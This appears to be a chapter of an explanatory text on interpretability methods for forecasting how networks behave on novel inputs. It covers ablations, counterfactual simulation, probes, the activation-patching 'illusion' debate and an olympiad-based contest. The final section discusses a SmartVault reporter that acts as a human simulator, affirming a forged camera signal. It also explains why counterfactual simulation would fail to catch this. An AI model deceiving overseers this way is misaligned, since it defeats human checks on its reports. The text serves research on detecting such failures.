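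A head *tracks violations* on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other symbols. For example, if a head gives the four symbols above weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.4 separates the third from the rest. Violations may get either more or less attention than the other symbols. A *hierarchical head* tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

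The researchers expected networks with a head that was hierarchical on familiar strings to follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the separating strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

They also compared this forecast with two alternatives. One used five general statistics about attention, such as the largest weight that a head gives to any symbol. The other used only the network's depth, width and weight decay. The table shows each predictor's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't. For the first column, the researchers fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. For the second, they tested the predictors on networks with a combination of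 depth and weight decay left out of the fitting.

| Basis of the forecast | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already tested networks with the same settings, the settings alone give the best forecast of how a network will behave on unseen inputs. If the settings are new, they are almost useless for forecasting, and evidence from inside the network works much better.

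The five statistics predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads, even though none of them refers to nesting. A program had to learn how to use the statistics from the behavior of other networks, whereas the researchers arrived at the hierarchical heads by thinking about what the nesting rule requires. Even so, because the scores were similar, a successful prediction is only weak evidence that the researchers understand what the heads do.

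### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Researchers often test whether a component matters by *ablating* it (removing or neutralizing its contribution). Li and colleagues forced every head in the parentheses networks to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effect on separating strings was much larger, and its direction depended on the kind of hierarchical head.

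*Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to violations. Networks with these heads rejected fewer separating strings after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads help the network check nesting.

*Sign-matching heads* are much more common. They favor violations if the whole string has more closing than opening parentheses, and the other symbols otherwise. Separating strings have equal numbers of both, so the heads favor the other symbols on these strings. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more separating strings after the ablation. These networks tended to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads interfered with it. The researchers found the same pattern when they ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

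This result applies to heads that the researchers classified by their behavior on the separating strings, but a real forecast could use only familiar strings. When they classified heads on familiar strings instead, ablating either kind of head tended to make networks reject fewer separating strings. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to favoring violations on separating ones. So the heads that support the forecast are not always the ones that suppress the rule.

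The ablations also raise a problem for explanations based on interventions. An ablation's effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on separating strings. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup components that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a component that seems unnecessary on training data could be essential on a novel input.

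### The same test on English questions

The second experiment used 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, which are the same word in the training sentences. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule wrongly moves "doesn't" instead of "does".

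The researchers looked for attention heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 networks. Of these 59, 76% preferred the main-clause rule on new sentences. Among all the networks that preferred this rule, 85% had such a head.

These figures imply that about 67% of the 79 networks preferred the main-clause rule, so someone who always predicted that rule would have been right that often. Finding the head raises the probability that a network prefers the rule to 76%, and not finding it lowers the probability to about 40%. Checking for the head therefore helps, but the forecast is much less reliable than the 96% for parentheses.

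Ablating these heads changed the average behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads' function is also unclear. In every familiar sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it could be implementing either rule.

### Predicting when a language model is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, expected the most reliable signs to be features that the network uses to produce its output. They tried to predict whether a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly when they changed a familiar kind of prompt. They used five tasks:

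- naming the recipient in sentences about two people, like the one about Juana and Kristi
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country in which a city lies
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

The changes affected details that shouldn't matter to someone who knows how to do the task. For example, the researchers replaced dollar signs with another currency symbol, used Chinese names, or added a fifth option, "The correct answer is A", to a multiple-choice question.

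Both of the researchers' methods start from an algorithm that earlier work found in language models. In the task with two names, the algorithm's variable records whether the answer is the first or second name. The researchers locate this variable in the model's activations with a linear alignment map trained on familiar prompts.

The first method, *counterfactual simulation*, then works as follows:

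1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer, along with the activations that hold the variable.
2. Copy these activations into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer in each of these runs, given the copied value.
4. Measure how strongly or how often the model's output agrees. The more it agrees, the more likely the method considers the answer to the new prompt to be correct.

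Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the first name. If it used the algorithm, copying the variable into runs on familiar prompts should make it give the first name there too. If this happens in 19 of 20 runs, the score is 0.95. If the model used another method, the copied activations may not contain a clear value, and perhaps only 11 of the 20 runs would give the first name.

The second method, *value probing*, doesn't need these extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the same activations. They then apply it to the new prompt and use the probability of the most likely value as the score. A probability of 98% for "first" suggests that the model's answer is correct, while 55% suggests that it may be wrong.

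The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer. They also trained a probe to predict correctness from the activations at the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word). The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For seven of the ten changes, the table gives the AUROC on familiar prompts and then the AUROC after the change. For confidence, it gives the best of four versions in each case.

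| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, another currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Two people, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Cities, another language | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Cities, different examples in the prompt | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
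| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation worked best for eight of the ten changes. The last-token probe did very well on some familiar tasks but then lost much of its accuracy, as happens when a probe relies on a feature that correlates with correct answers only in familiar prompts.

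Counterfactual simulation differs from the probe in both its method and the activations it uses, so the table doesn't show which difference matters. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe on both sets of activations. After the currency change, a correctness probe scored 0.69 on the activations that hold the algorithm's variables and 0.63 on the last token. The scores were 0.81 and 0.61 with Chinese names, and 0.91 and 0.81 for cities in another language. The choice of activations therefore seems to matter. In the other two tasks, the model holds the variable at the last token, so they add little evidence.

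Value probing also uses the right activations but often did worse than plain confidence, so using the right activations is not enough. Counterfactual simulation requires someone to have found at least part of the algorithm. Its advantage was small on the multiple-choice questions, where the known algorithm covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out the mathematics or the law.

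### Whether a predictive feature has to be a cause

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behavior. Taken literally, this conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that some features predicted behavior even though ablating them had no noticeable effect, or an effect in the wrong direction.

Much of the conflict disappears because the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues compare many networks. Training that leads to the nesting rule may also tend to produce certain heads as a side effect. Researchers could then use the heads to identify the networks that learned the rule, even if the heads contribute nothing to it. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where studies have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers without showing that one causes the other. Huang and colleagues compare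 many prompts given to one network, where a feature that plays no part in producing the answer can easily stop matching it when the prompt changes.

The two approaches also fail for different reasons. A side effect is useful only if training keeps producing it along with the rule. The hierarchical heads, for example, were less informative about networks trained with new settings. To establish the connection, researchers also need many similar networks whose behavior on new inputs they already know. This is practical for small networks but very expensive for large language models.

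Activations that affect a network's output can also be poor predictors of its behavior. Huang and colleagues found that swapping certain early-layer activations had strong effects, but these activations did not predict whether the final answer was right. They think the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. A component's causal role can also change with the input, as shown by the weak correlation between ablation effects on familiar and separating strings.

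Li and colleagues connect their position to an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in a successful theory, such as quarks or gravity, refer to things that exist and act on the world. Instrumentalists hold that a theory only has to predict what people observe. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist view, treating nesting as part of their own scientific model of the network and considering it good enough if it predicts the network's outputs. Huang and colleagues don't use these labels, but their requirement that a feature contribute to the output is closer to realism.

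### When a swap creates the effect it finds

Realists about mechanisms usually rely on interventions, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that swapping part of a network's activations can activate a *dormant pathway*, which plays no role in ordinary runs, and so change the output as though a feature had changed. They want additional evidence that the chosen part of the activations is the one the network uses, but they don't reject such swaps in general.

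Their worry is easiest to see in a tiny network that copies its input x. It has three hidden values, H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, and computes

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3 = x

In ordinary runs, H3 alone determines the output, because H2 is always zero and H1 never affects the output. With an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose researchers try to transfer the 5 into the first run by swapping along the direction that mixes H1 and H2 equally, instead of swapping H3. This splits the difference of 4 in H1 equally between H1 and H2, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5, even though H3 is still 1.

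Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the swapping method that the criticism mainly concerns, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. By their account, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that the network's next step ignores and a part that it responds to, and call the direction illusory if swapping along the second part alone has a much smaller effect than the full swap.

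Wu and colleagues apply this test to H3, which both sides consider the correct direction. The part that the output responds to is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, while the full swap raises it to 5. The test would therefore reject the correct direction.

This counterexample depends on whether the test rescales each part to a length of 1. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does this and say it would make the mismatch even larger, but in this network it removes the mismatch. The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The same happens for the direction that mixes H1 and H2, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. So in this network the test counts against both directions without rescaling and against neither with it, and it can't distinguish the good direction from the bad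 one.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real language models weak. Makelov and colleagues had searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for the variable that records the order of two names. Wu and colleagues reply that swaps in the layers where Makelov and colleagues reported an illusion produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 itself did the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find the variable at all.

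Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, which is how much a swap narrows the gap between the model's scores for the two names. That gap can shrink a lot without changing any of the model's answers. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the remaining probability, the gap halves but the correct name is still the more likely answer.

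In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for any other fact, so it is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

The two sides agree that swaps can activate pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs. Predicting behavior on novel inputs requires knowing whether any real input can activate them too. None can in the copying network, because H2 is zero for every input. But the one-layer parentheses networks show that a rule with no visible effect on familiar strings can determine the output on new ones. A dormant pathway may therefore be a useful warning of how a network could behave on new inputs, even if it is misleading as an explanation of what the network does on familiar ones.

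### A contest on olympiad problems

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on tasks they chose themselves. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a public contest that would test such methods on problems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems, and from similar sources. Each test item has a problem, a model that solves it and a kind of change to the problem. Entrants submit a program that predicts whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions.

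The changes include renaming variables, moving the problem to a different setting, and adding typos or irrelevant information. The organizers write the solution to each problem as a short computer program, so they can generate many variants and calculate the correct answers. They planned to use 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which would give about 240 test items.

Even strong models can fail on such variants. In examples chosen by the organizers, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording. On another, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when the same mathematics appeared in a different setting.

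The organizers tested two simple methods on a sample of the data, using one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the model's activations was right 58.4% of the time (±7.5 percentage points), so its lead over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, was barely larger than the margin. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning did better, at 69.2% (±10.1 points).

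The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website listed October 25, 2026 as the deadline for entries, and the organizers' proposal schedules the final leaderboard for December 1. Entrants may use output probabilities and other external signs as well as activations, so a high score would show that they can predict which solutions are fragile, but not necessarily that they understand the mechanism behind them.

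### Answers that nobody can grade

All these forecasts are about outputs that someone can check, for instance by looking up which country a city is in. In the SmartVault, people need to know whether a reporter's answer about a forged camera signal is true.

Researchers could not learn this from counterfactual simulation. Suppose they use familiar situations that people can judge to find the internal value that determines whether a reporter answers "yes" or "no" about the diamond. When a human simulator receives the forged signal, it computes a clear "yes" for this value. Copying that value into familiar runs would reliably make the reporter answer "yes" there too, so the method would give a high score to a wrong answer.

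Comparing many networks might help more. Researchers could train a large number of reporters in small simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth, and look for internal patterns that distinguish translators from simulators on familiar questions. They could then look for the same patterns in a reporter whose answers nobody can check. But the patterns would have to hold up under a much bigger change than in the parentheses experiment, where leaving out just one combination of depth and weight decay reduced the AUROC of the hierarchical heads from 0.85 to 0.73.
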